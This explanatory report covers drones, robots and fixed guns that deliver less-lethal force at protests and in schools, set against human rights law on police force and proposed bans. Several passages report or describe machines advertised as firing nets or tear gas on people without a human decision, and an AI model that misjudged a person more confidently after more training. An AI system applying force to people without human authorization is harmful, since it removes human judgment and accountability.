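# Autonomous and remote-controlled force in protest policing, and the case for human authorization

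## What these machines do and what rules govern police force

Protest policing is the management of marches, rallies and sit-ins, and of the disorder that sometimes breaks out in them. When police use force at protests, they mostly use less-lethal weapons, which are meant to stop or disperse people with a lower risk of death than a firearm, though they can kill. For most of their history, officers carried these weapons by hand and stood within range of the people they hit. Police forces, armies and manufacturers have now begun to put them on drones, robots and fixed mounts. The person firing may be streets away, and software may help find and track people.

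Some people want police to have these machines, some want to ban them at protests, and others would allow them only if a named person authorizes each use of force. Much of the disagreement depends on which parts of the job the machine does and what the law already requires of anyone who uses force on a crowd.

### The weapons

Chemical irritants, such as tear gas and pepper spray, cause pain in the eyes, skin and airways. Kinetic impact projectiles, such as rubber, plastic or sponge-tipped bullets, hurt by blunt impact. Stun grenades produce a blinding flash and a very loud bang. Water cannon knock people back or soak them with a high-pressure jet. Electroshock weapons, of which the Taser is the best known, fire two darts on wires and deliver a current that locks the muscles. Acoustic devices drive people off with painfully loud sound, and net guns wrap a person in a weighted net.

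Manufacturers keep introducing new devices. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026), a report from a Chinese police technology fair, describes a grenade-shaped device that emits 11,000 lumens of strobing light and sounds a 130-decibel siren instead of exploding.

Some of these weapons, such as sponge rounds, are aimed at one person, though they can miss. Others, such as tear gas, cover an area and affect everyone in it, including people who were trying to leave.

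### Eight steps in a use of force

An officer with a launcher goes from seeing to firing in a second or two and may never notice that this involves several steps. A machine can take over some of the steps and leave the others to a person, so it helps to distinguish them. Suppose someone in a crowd draws back an arm while holding something.

1. Detect: notice the raised arm.
2. Identify: work out whether the hand holds a bottle or a phone, and whether a throw is coming.
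3. Select: settle on the person the force will strike or, with gas, the patch of ground.
4. Authorize: decide that force is lawful and warranted at this moment.
5. Aim: point the weapon and keep it on a moving target.
6. Release: fire, drop or switch on.
7. Watch the effect: see whom it hit, whether anyone has fallen, whether people are running toward a blocked street.
8. Stop: hold the next shot, or end a discharge that is still going on.

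Whether an operator can stop force once it has begun depends on the weapon. An operator can shut off a water cannon or cut the current of an electroshock weapon, but can't recall a sponge round or stop a gas canister from emptying. A stop button therefore protects people from those two weapons only if someone presses it before the round or canister is released.

Under **remote control**, a person performs all eight steps from somewhere else, and the machine supplies the weapon, the camera and the radio link. A drone may hold its height or steer around a lamp post automatically, but the person is still the one using the force.

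In **assisted aiming**, software performs the fifth step. The operator chooses the target and decides whether to shoot, while the software tracks the target and helps the shot hit it. In some designs the software also times the sixth step. The operator still decides to shoot by holding down the trigger, but the weapon fires only when the aim is good.

In **supervised autonomy**, software detects, identifies and selects targets while a person oversees it. The term covers two arrangements. The machine either waits for the person's approval before using force, or uses force unless the person stops it in time. Only the second is autonomous force in the strict sense, meaning that the machine selects the person or area and fires with no further human decision.

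Under **full autonomy**, someone switches the machine on and sets its limits, perhaps hours earlier, and nobody is in a position to intervene before it fires. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines autonomous weapons systems as those that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. That definition covers both fully autonomous machines and supervised ones that go ahead unless a person stops them. The organization expects police as well as armies to use such weapons.

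In news reports and sales material, "autonomous" often means only that a machine moves by itself. *Drones and Robots*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, describes police machines as remote-controlled and sometimes autonomous. Its example of an autonomous one is the Knightscope security robot, which patrols parks and parking garages. A robot like that can drive itself and have no means of hurting anyone. Much of the confusion about police robots comes from assuming that a machine that drives itself can also fire a weapon by itself.

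### What vendors advertise and what police have used

The Chinese company Nexwise makes a robot dog that carries a net launcher. Tay, who saw it at a fair in Jiangsu province in September 2026, reports that it will fire a net at someone who raises a knife in front of it. It is trained on more than 200 scenarios and is supposed to respond to them on its own. Nexwise has sold machines of this type to 30 Chinese cities. Police in Zhuhai and elsewhere use the dog on the streets, and it appeared at China's National Games in 2025 and at other major public events.

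Taken at face value, this is autonomous force at public gatherings. But the company had described its net-firing dog differently five months earlier. Mandal (2026), in *DSA 2026*, a report for the defence publisher Janes from an arms exhibition in Kuala Lumpur, spoke to the same Nexwise director whom Tay later interviewed. In that account the robot detects a possible threat, alerts a command centre and locks on, and operators then send further instructions remotely, for example to broadcast a warning. That is supervised autonomy of the waiting kind, or something close to it. The September model may be a newer one, or the dog may have two modes, or a demonstration may simply have made for a stronger description. A record of a net fired at a real suspect with no operator involved would settle the matter. Tay describes a demonstration and reports no such firing. (Tay was in China on a programme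 that the China Public Diplomacy Association organized, which is one more reason to treat the account as a view of the showroom.)

A second Chinese machine, the RT-G, is a 125-kilogram ball that rolls on land and floats on water. According to heise's *Fighting crime*, its weapons include a net gun, tear gas, grenades and a sound device. Its software is supposed to recognize illegal acts and wanted faces, after which the robot either informs officers or incapacitates the suspect itself. eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous ‘Spherical’ Robot Police Unit in Cities* (2026) repeats the claim and says the ball already patrols beside officers, though the videos that spread the story date from 2024. A writer on the Kowatek blog thought the ball in such footage was remote-controlled, but one blogger's impression is weak evidence. None of these accounts describes the RT-G using a weapon on anyone, with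 or without an operator.

Claims of this sort are at least a decade old. Security Magazine's *China Unveils Weaponized Robot Security Guard* (2016) introduced the AnBot, an armed Chinese security robot. The article listed patrolling, monitoring, emergency calls and recharging as the robot's autonomous functions, but not firing.

Other products from the same 2026 fair still rely on a person to operate the police equipment, even as their makers describe them. In *Public security tech expo in Lianyungang showcases hummingbird flying vehicles*, Wang and Liang (2026) describe trying the cockpit of the ZR-028, a one-seat police aircraft. A company executive told them that a pilot wearing the right helmet can lock onto a target by looking at it and then launch a net. The system thus helps an officer who is present overhead aim. *第三届公共安全科技装备展连云港开幕* (胡, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the fair's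 opening, describes driverless patrol cars that choose their own way through shopping districts and main roads while staff remotely operate the police equipment on board from a central platform.

The police robots that Chinese residents are likely to meet can be even less forceful. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) describes a 1.88-metre machine that works at a Hangzhou intersection and has no gun. It spots e-bike riders without helmets, politely warns them and waves its arms in time with the traffic.

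Outside China, the documented cases are mostly pilot projects. In June 2026 the sheriff's office in Sacramento County, California, posted a video of a deputy in goggles flying a drone through a cluttered house and using a magnet to pull a knife out of a suspect's hand (Schneier, 2026, *Robot Police Officers*). In Albania, the newspaper article *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* examined the hardware of a drone that came down in Tirana in November 2026 and had reportedly dropped tear gas on protesters. The table adds two systems often discussed in the debate: the guns that the Israeli army has mounted in the West Bank city of Hebron and a Taser-carrying drone that the American company Axon has proposed.

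| System | Who or what releases the force | Place on the scale | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento magnet drone | Pilot | Remote control | Used on a suspect in a house |
| Tirana tear-gas drones | Presumably a pilot | Remote control | Press reports of use on a crowd |
| Axon Taser drone | Pilot | Remote control | Proposal |
| Jiangsu driverless patrol car | Remote operator | Remote control, with self-driving | On show; no reported use of force |
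| Hebron guns | Soldier at a distance | Assisted aiming | Installed |
| ZR-028 aircraft with net launcher | Pilot on board | Assisted aiming | On sale; no reported firing at a suspect |
| Nexwise net-firing robot dog | The machine in one account, perhaps an operator in another | Supervised or full autonomy, as advertised | In police use; no reported firing at a suspect |
| RT-G rolling robot | The machine, as advertised | Full autonomy, as advertised | On patrol with officers; no reported firing at a suspect |

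As of early December 2026, no reliable public account describes a police machine that picked a person, or part of a crowd, and released force at them without a human decision. The closest documented case is a net fired at a trade fair. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than a denial would be, since a police force that had used such a machine would have little reason to announce it, and robot dogs are already out at public events. Guariglia (2026), in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, argues that American legislators have very little time left to write rules. That urgency may be justified, but as far as anyone has shown, human operators have controlled all the force that police have so far delivered by machine.

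### The principles of police force

Human rights law governs police force, and it is stricter than the law of war. Its fullest statement on protests is the Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly*. The Committee is the group of independent experts who interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on such freedoms. Its comments carry authority but are not statutes, and ICNL's *General Comment 37*, a short guide from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, notes that this one does not automatically change any country's law. The Covenant binds only the states that have joined it. China, where many of the machines above come from, signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

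The Human Rights Committee names five principles for any use of force and adds that those who use force must be accountable for each use.

*Legality* means that domestic law must permit the force and limit it. A statute that lets officers use "all necessary force" to clear a street is too loose.

*Necessity* means that police may use force only when nothing milder would work. They must first try non-violent means and give a warning, unless that would plainly be useless. They may use only the minimum force needed and must stop once the need has passed, for instance when they have safely caught a violent person.

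*Proportionality* limits how much harm a legitimate aim can justify. Police may not use force likely to cause more than negligible injury against people who resist passively, such as protesters who sit down and refuse to move, even if no gentler method would work.

*Precaution* applies before the event. Commanders must plan to minimize injury and may deploy only officers trained in policing assemblies. States must put every weapon, including less-lethal ones, through strict independent testing.

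*Non-discrimination* forbids using force on people because of their race, opinion, disability or similar characteristics. The Committee asks police to watch for discriminatory effects, especially from new technologies.

*Accountability* requires a prompt and transparent report of every use of force. Where someone is hurt, the report must explain why force was used and what its consequences were, in enough detail to show whether the force was necessary and proportionate. States must also investigate suspected abuses, hold the responsible individuals to account and give victims a remedy.

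Necessity and proportionality bear most directly on machines, because they are judgements about a particular moment. A person who threw a bottle a few seconds ago may now be running away or lying on the ground. Someone therefore has to answer the fourth of the eight steps again before every release, using the latest information from the seventh.

The Committee's rules also vary by weapon. Police should, as far as possible, direct force at a specific person or group engaged in or threatening violence. Tear gas and water cannon are hard to direct this precisely, so the Committee treats them as a last resort, to be used only after a spoken warning and a real chance to leave, and it asks police to guard against stampedes and harm to bystanders. It groups rubber-coated metal bullets with firearms. Police may fire them only at targeted individuals, and only to confront an imminent threat of death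 or serious injury. The rules for a drone that can carry either a gas canister or a launcher for impact rounds therefore depend on which one it is carrying.

### Peaceful assembly and the violent few

All of this applies to force against anyone, but people at a protest are also protected by the right of peaceful assembly in Article 21 of the Covenant. It covers non-violent gatherings for purposes such as expressing a view, whether people stand still or march, and even if the organizers did not meet every legal formality. States must allow these gatherings, help make them possible, for example by closing roads, and protect the people in them from attack.

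The Human Rights Committee defines "peaceful" fairly broadly. It counts as violence only physical force against others that is likely to injure or kill, or serious damage to property. Pushing, shoving and blocking traffic do not count. In unclear cases, an assembly is presumed peaceful.

The most important rule for any weapon aimed at a crowd is that isolated violence by some participants does not make the others, or the assembly as a whole, violent. If ten people in a march of five thousand throw stones, the rest keep the full protection of Article 21. The ten lose that protection but keep their other rights, including the right not to suffer unnecessary or disproportionate force. Taking part in the gathering stops being protected only when violence is manifestly widespread.

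Carrying a helmet, a gas mask or even an object that could pass for a weapon is not necessarily enough to make someone's conduct violent. The Committee calls for each case to be judged on evidence of violent intent, local custom and the risk the object presents. Software that reacts to a knife-shaped object in a raised hand does only a small, early part of that assessment.

### Two kinds of authorization

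"Authorized" can refer to two different decisions, and people often confuse them when arguing about police machines. Command authorization is a senior officer's decision to allow the use of a type of weapon at an event. Authorization of each discharge is an identified person's decision to permit a specific shot, release or shock.

Suppose a commander gives command authorization at three o'clock, allowing tear gas in a square where a group is attacking a police line. By twenty past three, when a drone carrying a canister hovers over the square, the attackers have moved into a side street and a family is stuck against a fence where the attackers had stood. The commander's authorization is still formally valid, but dropping the canister there requires a new decision, which only someone looking at the square now can make.

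In ordinary policing, the second decision needs no special procedure, because the officer holding the launcher has to choose to fire it. Remote control and assisted aiming still leave that choice to a person, at a distance. A machine that locks on and waits for approval does too, at least formally. With autonomous force, a commander could approve the machine for the afternoon, and after that no person would decide on any single release.

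Existing rules are more explicit about who may order police to disperse an assembly than about who must decide on each discharge of a weapon. The Human Rights Committee allows dispersal only in exceptional cases, on conditions set out in domestic law, and only on the order of a duly authorized official. A peaceful but highly disruptive protest generally qualifies only if the disruption is "serious and sustained". For each discharge, the Committee requires accountability, a record and a justification. It rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons at assemblies but does not otherwise spell out that a person must decide on each discharge. The principles were developed around officers who held the weapons themselves, so a person already decided on every shot.

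## The case for letting machines deliver less-lethal force

Supporters of these machines argue that distance protects officers and gives them more time to judge a threat. An officer who sees a hand come out of a pocket may have a second to work out whether it holds a phone or a knife, and a wrong guess can kill the officer or the other person. If the same officer is watching through a drone's camera from three streets away, a knife endangers only the drone. The officer has time to see what the hand holds, tell the person to drop it, or back the drone off and do nothing.

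Axon, the company that makes the Taser, wrote this idea into the rules it proposed for a Taser-carrying drone. Police Magazine's *Axon Developing TASER Drone for Active Shooter Response* (2022) lists three of these "laws". The second requires operators who are in no immediate danger to de-escalate whenever they can and to use the least force that will work. This fits well with the legal principle of necessity. An officer pelted with bottles may have to fire to avoid injury, but an operator whose drone is pelted risks losing only the drone and so has fewer lawful reasons to fire.

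Using a machine also keeps officers out of reach, where they are harder to injure. Software can hold a weapon on a moving person more steadily than a tired officer can. The machine's camera can record an encounter from start to finish, and Axon's third law would require a record of every use of force, including video, sound and operating data, for an oversight committee to review.

In the Associated Press article *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper now at a Washington think tank, said automated systems could reduce violence because they have no emotion and aim better. He also worried that without international rules, it was only a matter of time before such systems used deadly force.

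The most ambitious claim is that a machine could take the place of a gun. Axon reviewed the Washington Post's records of fatal police shootings and estimated that police could probably have used a less-lethal drone instead in 57% of them. It thought that adding a better handheld Taser might avert up to 72%. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reports that the company did not share the analysis when asked about it. The estimate is also weaker than it sounds, because the drone would have had to be nearby and in the air in time, and its darts would have had to work.

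### The guns at Hebron and Aroub

Soldiers have already used one such system on crowds. In 2022 the Israeli army mounted a remote-controlled gun over a roadblock on Shuhada Street in Hebron, where soldiers and Palestinian protesters often clash. The gun can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, according to *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, an article from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reposted by the French academic group AURDIP. The army called the installation a pilot, said it would use only sponge-tipped bullets at that stage, and ruled out live ammunition. It also put two of the guns on a guard tower above the Aroub refugee camp, a few miles away.

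The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes the system. A soldier inside the guard tower watches the crowd on camera and picks a person. Image-processing software then locks onto that person and follows them. According to the company's chief executive, Michal Mor, the soldier can lock the gun onto a specific part of the body. The soldier presses a button to fire, but the gun shoots only after the software has accounted for distance, wind and velocity. Mor told the Associated Press that a person always chooses both the target and the type of round, which would make this assisted aiming.

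On this basis, the army said the guns reduce the risk to soldiers, improve supervision of soldiers, and let them aim at "less sensitive" areas of the body and avoid bystanders. The argument about aim is a serious one for sponge rounds. Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* notes that Palestinians have lost eyes to these rounds, and a system that reliably hit the thigh it was pointed at would prevent some of these injuries.

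Accurate aim would do nothing for tear gas, which isn't aimed at a particular part of the body, and people in Aroub complained mostly about gas. They told the Associated Press that the guns had repeatedly drenched the camp with it. A shopkeeper, Hussein al-Muzyeen, said people there knew to keep every door and window shut. The army had promised to use only sponge rounds, but either that promise covered only Hebron or it did not last.

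Residents also said that the guns fired without warning, and Kamel Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, said they were faster than the soldiers. This is the opposite of what we would expect if safety made operators patient. But the comparison with soldiers is one young man's impression from outside the tower, and an operator may still be careful with a gun that moves and fires quickly. Much better evidence would be a log of how long operators watched before firing and how often they locked on to someone and then didn't fire. Neither news report includes such figures.

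In Hebron, the activist Issa Amro had different objections: any failure could hurt many of the hundreds of people who pass the gun, and Palestinians had become test subjects for an unaccountable industry. Both reports describe the guns as they were in 2022, when the army still described them as a test and would not discuss plans for other sites.

Smart Shooter's software isn't limited to less-lethal rounds. Vice found two other turrets on the company's website that can each carry an assault rifle. The Hebron gun is less lethal only because of what the army chooses to load.

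### Axon's Taser drone

Axon first took a fairly narrow proposal, called Project Ion, to its AI ethics board of outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Police would send a Taser-carrying drone toward an armed person when approaching that person would endanger officers, hoping to avoid shooting the person. The board studied the proposal for more than a year and worked out a possible pilot.

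The board's discussions are some of the best evidence that the case is strong, because most of the members who saw its appeal still voted against the pilot. In The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*, Barry Friedman, the New York University law professor who chaired the board, recalls that every member understood why police might want less-lethal force from a distance. Members with police experience described fatal police shootings that such a drone might have prevented. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot, largely because members feared that police would misuse the drone and use force more often. It had agreed early on to rule out some uses, including crowd control at protests.

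A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, 2022, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company had begun developing a Taser drone for schools and other public places, a use the board had never reviewed. Smith had already described such a system in his 2019 book, *The End of Killing*. In an imaginary attack on a daycare center, the system responds in two seconds: software detects gunfire, a drone drops from its housing within a second, a vision algorithm searches for muzzle flashes, and police fire the Taser remotely.

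The 2022 version was slower and involved more people. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes drones stored in ceiling units that look like smoke detectors. A teacher would press a panic button, and a trained remote pilot would take over. The drone would carry a loudspeaker to give orders and up to four Taser darts, and if those failed, the pilot could ram the attacker with it. Live feeds from the school's cameras would help the pilot navigate.

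Software would help with aiming, but Axon said an "authenticated and authorized human operator" would make every decision to use force and would first agree to take legal and moral responsibility for it. The control system would keep a complete record of who did what. The company most eager to build the drone had therefore accepted, on paper, something close to human authorization of each discharge. Axon planned a working prototype for 2023 and a finished product for 2024.

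Nine of the board's 12 members resigned. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a Chicago community organizer, was one of the four members who had voted for the narrow pilot, but she found the school plan fanciful. Smith paused the program on June 5, three days after announcing it. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) quotes his statement that the drone was "an idea, not a product" and that the delivery date had only indicated what might be possible.

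Smith kept pursuing the idea. In January 2023, at an Axon conference in Las Vegas, he announced partnerships with several drone companies and demonstrated new drone technology. In April the company said it saw opportunities to put less-lethal weapons on robots in the longer term. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground robots, some of which can make a bang as loud as a semiautomatic rifle to disorient people. In September a spokesman told The Markup that interest in a Taser drone was highest in areas of public safety where it could save the lives of officers and the public. He said the company was still exploring the concept and had nothing for sale.

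The purpose had shifted from police standoffs to school shootings and then partly back, while the machine stayed much the same. A company or police force could change the purpose again. The argument is strongest for the narrow version, which concerns an armed person whom police might otherwise shoot. Most people at a protest, including many who break the law there, are not in that position.

### Drones against school shooters

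Another company, the startup Mithril Defense in Austin, Texas, went ahead with the school idea. Its founder, Justin Marston, took the idea for its system, Campus Guardian Angel, from the cheap attack drones in Ukraine. The drones wait in boxes near the ceilings of school corridors. When a teacher raises the alarm through an app or a panic button, pilots in Austin, several of them professional drone racers, fly the drones toward the attacker using the school's security cameras and a three-dimensional map of the building. The company aims to launch the drones within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and stop the attack within a minute (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

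The drones flash strobe lights, sound sirens, spray pepper gel and, if nothing else works, crash into the attacker. Accounts differ on how they deliver the irritant. The Droning Company's *Drones May Stop School Shootings* (2025) describes a modified paintball gun that fires pepper rounds, while Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) says that the drones spray gel and fire no projectiles. Reported top speeds range from 50 to 100 miles per hour. At the weight and speed given for the Colorado demonstration, 2.5 pounds and 60 miles per hour, a drone carries about 400 joules, roughly three times the energy of a professional pitcher's fastball. "You probably don't die," Marston said of being hit by one, though he expects extreme pain.

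People fly the drones and decide what they do. The company's co-founder, Bill King, says he is often asked whether artificial intelligence operates them, and that people find it reassuring when he says no.

Drones in schools give a practical example of the restraint argument. If a student is walking down a corridor with a gun but has not fired it, the pilots can talk through the drone's radio and try to persuade the student to put it down. An officer who came round the corner and met the same student might well shoot. If the attacker is already firing, the pilots immediately use pepper gel or fly the drone into the attacker. In Iowa Public Radio's *3 states are testing out drones as a way to stop school* (2026), Marston also says that officers who arrive later are less likely to make a mistake in the heat of the moment if the drone has already weakened the attacker and they have been told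 through an earpiece what they are walking into.

A drone pilot's ability to wait is in some tension with the rest of the company's pitch. The company mainly sells speed, since children in a room with a gunman can't wait, and fifteen seconds leaves little time to find out whether the alarm is real. It relies on school police officers to check, and its staff also listen to the teacher's voice. Khristof Oborski, its director of tactical operations, said that a frantic, screaming caller is a strong sign that the alarm is genuine.

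Accounts also differ on who permits the force. The Washington Times (2025) reported that only a sworn officer of the school district may authorize it. Nine months later, The Colorado Sun described staff at the command center in Texas deciding second by second whether to launch, switch on the lights, spray or ram, while in close contact with police and school staff. Both accounts could be right if the officer gives a general go-ahead and the company's staff decide when to use force. In that case, a public official would give something like command authorization, and private employees, possibly in another state, would authorize each discharge.

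The 2026 trials are small. *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports at least nine participating schools, with three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. The first was Deltona High School in Florida, where the company planned to install 39 drones, according to *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026). Florida paid $557,000 for its pilot and approved another $564,000 before the drones had faced an attacker. In October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still described the 15 seconds as the company's aim.

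The only testing so far has been drills. In January 2026, police officers, state troopers and federal officials spent a day at an empty high school in Boerne, Texas, while drones searched the halls, carried medical supplies to actors playing the wounded and confronted a pretend gunman. The Texas Tribune's *Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings* reported 25 demonstrations by then. The company has also run exercises with the FBI. In Von Quednow's *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*, Marston called them "very positive" but gave no results. He said he wants a formal study in a peer-reviewed journal and has applied for grants to pay for one.

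Florida's review probably won't show much about whether the drones work. The state plans to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. But shootings at any one school are so rare that three schools could go many years without one even if the drones don't work. The drills could provide more useful data, such as how often pilots reached the right person, how often they hit someone else, and what happened when the attacker shut a door, which the drones cannot open.

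None of this concerns protests yet, and the company presents the drones as a last resort for threats to life. Even in schools, that limit is a little unclear. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could intervene if a student pulled a knife. Beyond schools, he has said that they could help "anywhere there's a mass gathering." In Campus Safety Magazine's *Highland Park ISD Considers Drones for Active Shooter Prevention*, King talked of close air support for anyone who carries a gun into danger, including security guards. Police watching a large march for a possible gunman could make a reasonable case for having such drones overhead. The drones' pepper gel would then also be available to them when somebody threw a bottle.

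### Letting the machine decide

In all three proposals, a person decides whether to fire. But if officers use force badly because they are afraid, the argument would seem to extend to letting a machine decide.

In *Can new technology mitigate the largest threat to police legitimacy?*, a trade article written for a California training program for police leaders, police lieutenant Chad Morris imagines an officer driving at night to a riot at a state capitol. The officer fears getting hurt and facing a lawsuit like the one that followed the last riot, when police fired rubber bullets at a man who was throwing things. The officer daydreams about a weapon with imaging software that would scan people's movements and physical signs for hints that they were about to attack. A guided trigger, of a type already sold for rifles, would lock onto the target, and a laser would fire at exactly the strength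 needed to overcome the resistance. Morris writes that such a weapon would remove the guesswork about when to use force and how much, reduce deaths, and lower officers' legal exposure.

That would hand over the first six of the eight steps, including the decision that force is warranted. Morris stops short of recommending this and wants more research, written policies and safeguards. He grants that most Americans cannot accept a machine making this decision alone and that mistaking a harmless gesture for a threat could have dire consequences. He also quotes the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, who objected that using such a machine means deciding in advance, on hypothetical facts, a question that only a real emergency can justify answering. In the end, the imagined officer dismisses the vision as "Pollyanna nonsense" and wakes from a dream.

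Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made a more careful version of the argument about war. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that a robot with no need to protect itself can hold its fire when it is unsure of the target, and so might obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do. His design included an "ethical governor," software that blocks any shot the rules forbid. To use such a governor at a protest, engineers would have to turn necessity and proportionality into conditions that a computer can check.

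Police could, however, use the governor to refuse shots without letting it start them. The guns at Hebron already hold a round until the aim is good, and a designer could in principle make them also hold it when a child walks into the line of fire or the soldier has aimed at a face. This would offer much of what attracts people to the autonomous version, its steadiness and immunity to panic, while a person still decided on every shot.

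### What would have to be true

Applied to protests, the case for these machines depends on the following factual claims.

1. Operators who are out of danger wait longer and use force less often than officers in the street. Safety and distance do not make firing easier for them.
2. The machine replaces something worse, such as a firearm, and police do not use it on people they would otherwise have left alone.
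3. A sponge round, gas canister or electric shock causes no more injury when a machine delivers it than when an officer does, and better aim means less.
4. Crowds are calmer, or at least no angrier, when they face a machine instead of a line of police.
5. Cameras and software can show who in a crowd is a threat, well enough and quickly enough to act on.
6. The person who approves the force has the time, the view and the freedom to refuse.
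7. The recordings are complete, police keep them, and they reach the people who investigate injuries as well as the people who were hurt.

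## The case for banning machine force at protests

Opponents of these machines doubt most of those seven claims, but part of their case would stand even if all seven were true. Being shot by a machine could still be an insult to the person hit, even if the machine never missed, and a police force that used its drones carefully could still pass them on to one that didn't. The groups that make this case don't all want the same ban, and some would accept machines that others would outlaw.

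### What each group would ban

The earliest proposal came in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It called for an international ban on lethal weapons that identify and fire on people without meaningful human intervention. Most of the debate until then had been about war. According to *Keep Killer Robots Out of Policing* (2014), Human Rights Watch's press release for the report, nobody had assessed the risks in law enforcement in detail. The report based its case on the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity. The proposed ban did not cover remotely piloted drones, which the report treated as an earlier stage of the technology.

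By 2025 Human Rights Watch had added peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy to the list and revised its proposed ban. It now wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control over all use of force, in policing as well as war. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that lack such control or that target people, and would regulate the rest. At least 129 countries support negotiating a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, though not necessarily this version.

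The prohibition on targeting people matters most for the police because they rarely use weapons on anything else. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) concludes that such a rule would keep all autonomous weapons, including less-lethal ones, out of policing. Amnesty counts a weapon as autonomous only if it applies force without an immediate human command, so its ban does not cover a drone whose pilot fires the weapon. It also seems not to cover a machine that locks on to someone and waits for a person to order the shot.

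In *The Right to Peaceful Assembly* (2019), a submission to the Human Rights Committee, Amnesty International treats systems that deliver force "through remote control, or automatically" as semi-autonomous. It would allow police to use them at assemblies only if police can ensure that the force is legal, necessary and proportionate at every moment, and only if an individual can be held to account for every decision. It calls for a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

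Where remote-controlled force is permitted, Amnesty's rules for ordinary less-lethal weapons still apply. Under them, police may fire impact rounds only at people who are being violent toward someone else, only at the legs or lower torso, and never to disperse a crowd. Amnesty's limits on tear gas are close to the Human Rights Committee's. Amnesty would also prohibit using some rounds that combine effects, such as impact and a chemical irritant, for crowd control. A soldier could in principle fire the Hebron gun within these rules, but a drone that sprays pepper balls over a march would probably break several of them, even with an attentive pilot.

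Amnesty asked the Human Rights Committee to oppose machines that can "select, attack, injure and kill" without meaningful human control. The ban in the Committee's 2020 comment is narrower and covers only weapons "where lethal force can be used". That wording may not cover a robot that fires nets on its own, although a lawyer could argue that it covers gas canisters and sponge rounds, which sometimes kill.

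In June 2026, EFF asked American lawmakers for a much broader ban, which would stop police drones and robots from physically harming anyone, no matter who controls them. The ban would cover pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers and deliberate collisions. EFF also wants cities and states not to buy armed machines. In 2022, San Francisco became the first city to ban police from using deadly force through robots, but EFF considers that rule too weak because it leaves out less-lethal force. EFF's ban would probably allow what the Sacramento drone did when it pulled a knife away with a magnet, since it hurt no one.

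| Machine | Human Rights Watch (2025) | Amnesty International | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot dog that fires a net with no human decision | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Piloted drone that drops tear gas | Outside the proposed prohibitions | Allow on strict conditions | Ban |
| Fixed gun with assisted aiming | Outside the proposed prohibitions | Allow on strict conditions | Ban, if a fixed gun counts as a robot |

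### The warning of 2015

Governments heard about remote-controlled tear gas more than a decade ago. *Tear Gassing by Remote Control* (Crowley, 2015) surveyed machines that companies and police forces were developing or selling to deliver chemical irritants from a distance, including ground robots, drones, multi-barrelled launchers and devices fixed to building walls. Crowley presented the findings to the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention in The Hague in December 2015.

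That treaty forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it, provided the "types and quantities" suit law enforcement. Its members had never agreed which delivery devices meet that test. Crowley, a researcher at the University of Bradford, wanted strict regulation of devices that police could use lawfully and a ban only on those that were inherently unsuitable, such as those that could release dangerous amounts of gas in an enclosed space. He asked the treaty's governing bodies to draw up a list.

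Some of the devices already worked without a human decision. The Intercept singled out one from the survey, a German company's machine that automatically releases tear gas during a suspected robbery. Such a device needs no artificial intelligence, and it affects everyone in the room, which may include the shopkeeper. Autonomous less-lethal force has therefore been possible for longer, and with much simpler technology, than talk of killer robots suggests.

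### Judgment in advance

The argument that these groups use most is that nobody can program judgment ahead of time. It goes roughly like this:

1. Police may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate at that moment.
2. Designers cannot foresee every situation that a machine will meet.
3. A machine that follows fixed instructions will therefore sometimes use force unlawfully.
4. A machine that adapts to its surroundings is unpredictable, so nobody really controls it.
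5. Police therefore cannot lawfully leave the decision to use force to either kind of machine.

The first three steps were already in Human Rights Watch's 2014 report. Amnesty International added the fourth in 2024, when it was less plausible to imagine a robot working through a list of written rules. Human Rights Watch similarly revised its 2014 claim that robots could not be "pre-programmed" for every circumstance, writing "pre-programmed or trained" in 2025.

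Human Rights Watch argues that training may not help, citing a scholar's test of a type of AI model that a weapon could use. The model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that wheelchairs would go forwards. After training on more data, it made the same mistake with higher confidence.

At a protest, a machine may lack the context it needs to judge a threat. Whether a shove started a fight or was a response to one may depend on something that happened a minute earlier, outside the camera's view. Human Rights Watch also counts the history of the demonstration, the reputation of the people in it and the general atmosphere as relevant context. It points out that a machine may change the behaviour it is assessing. Someone who doesn't know how to act in front of an armed robot may look frightened or agitated, and the robot may then treat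 the agitation as a threat.

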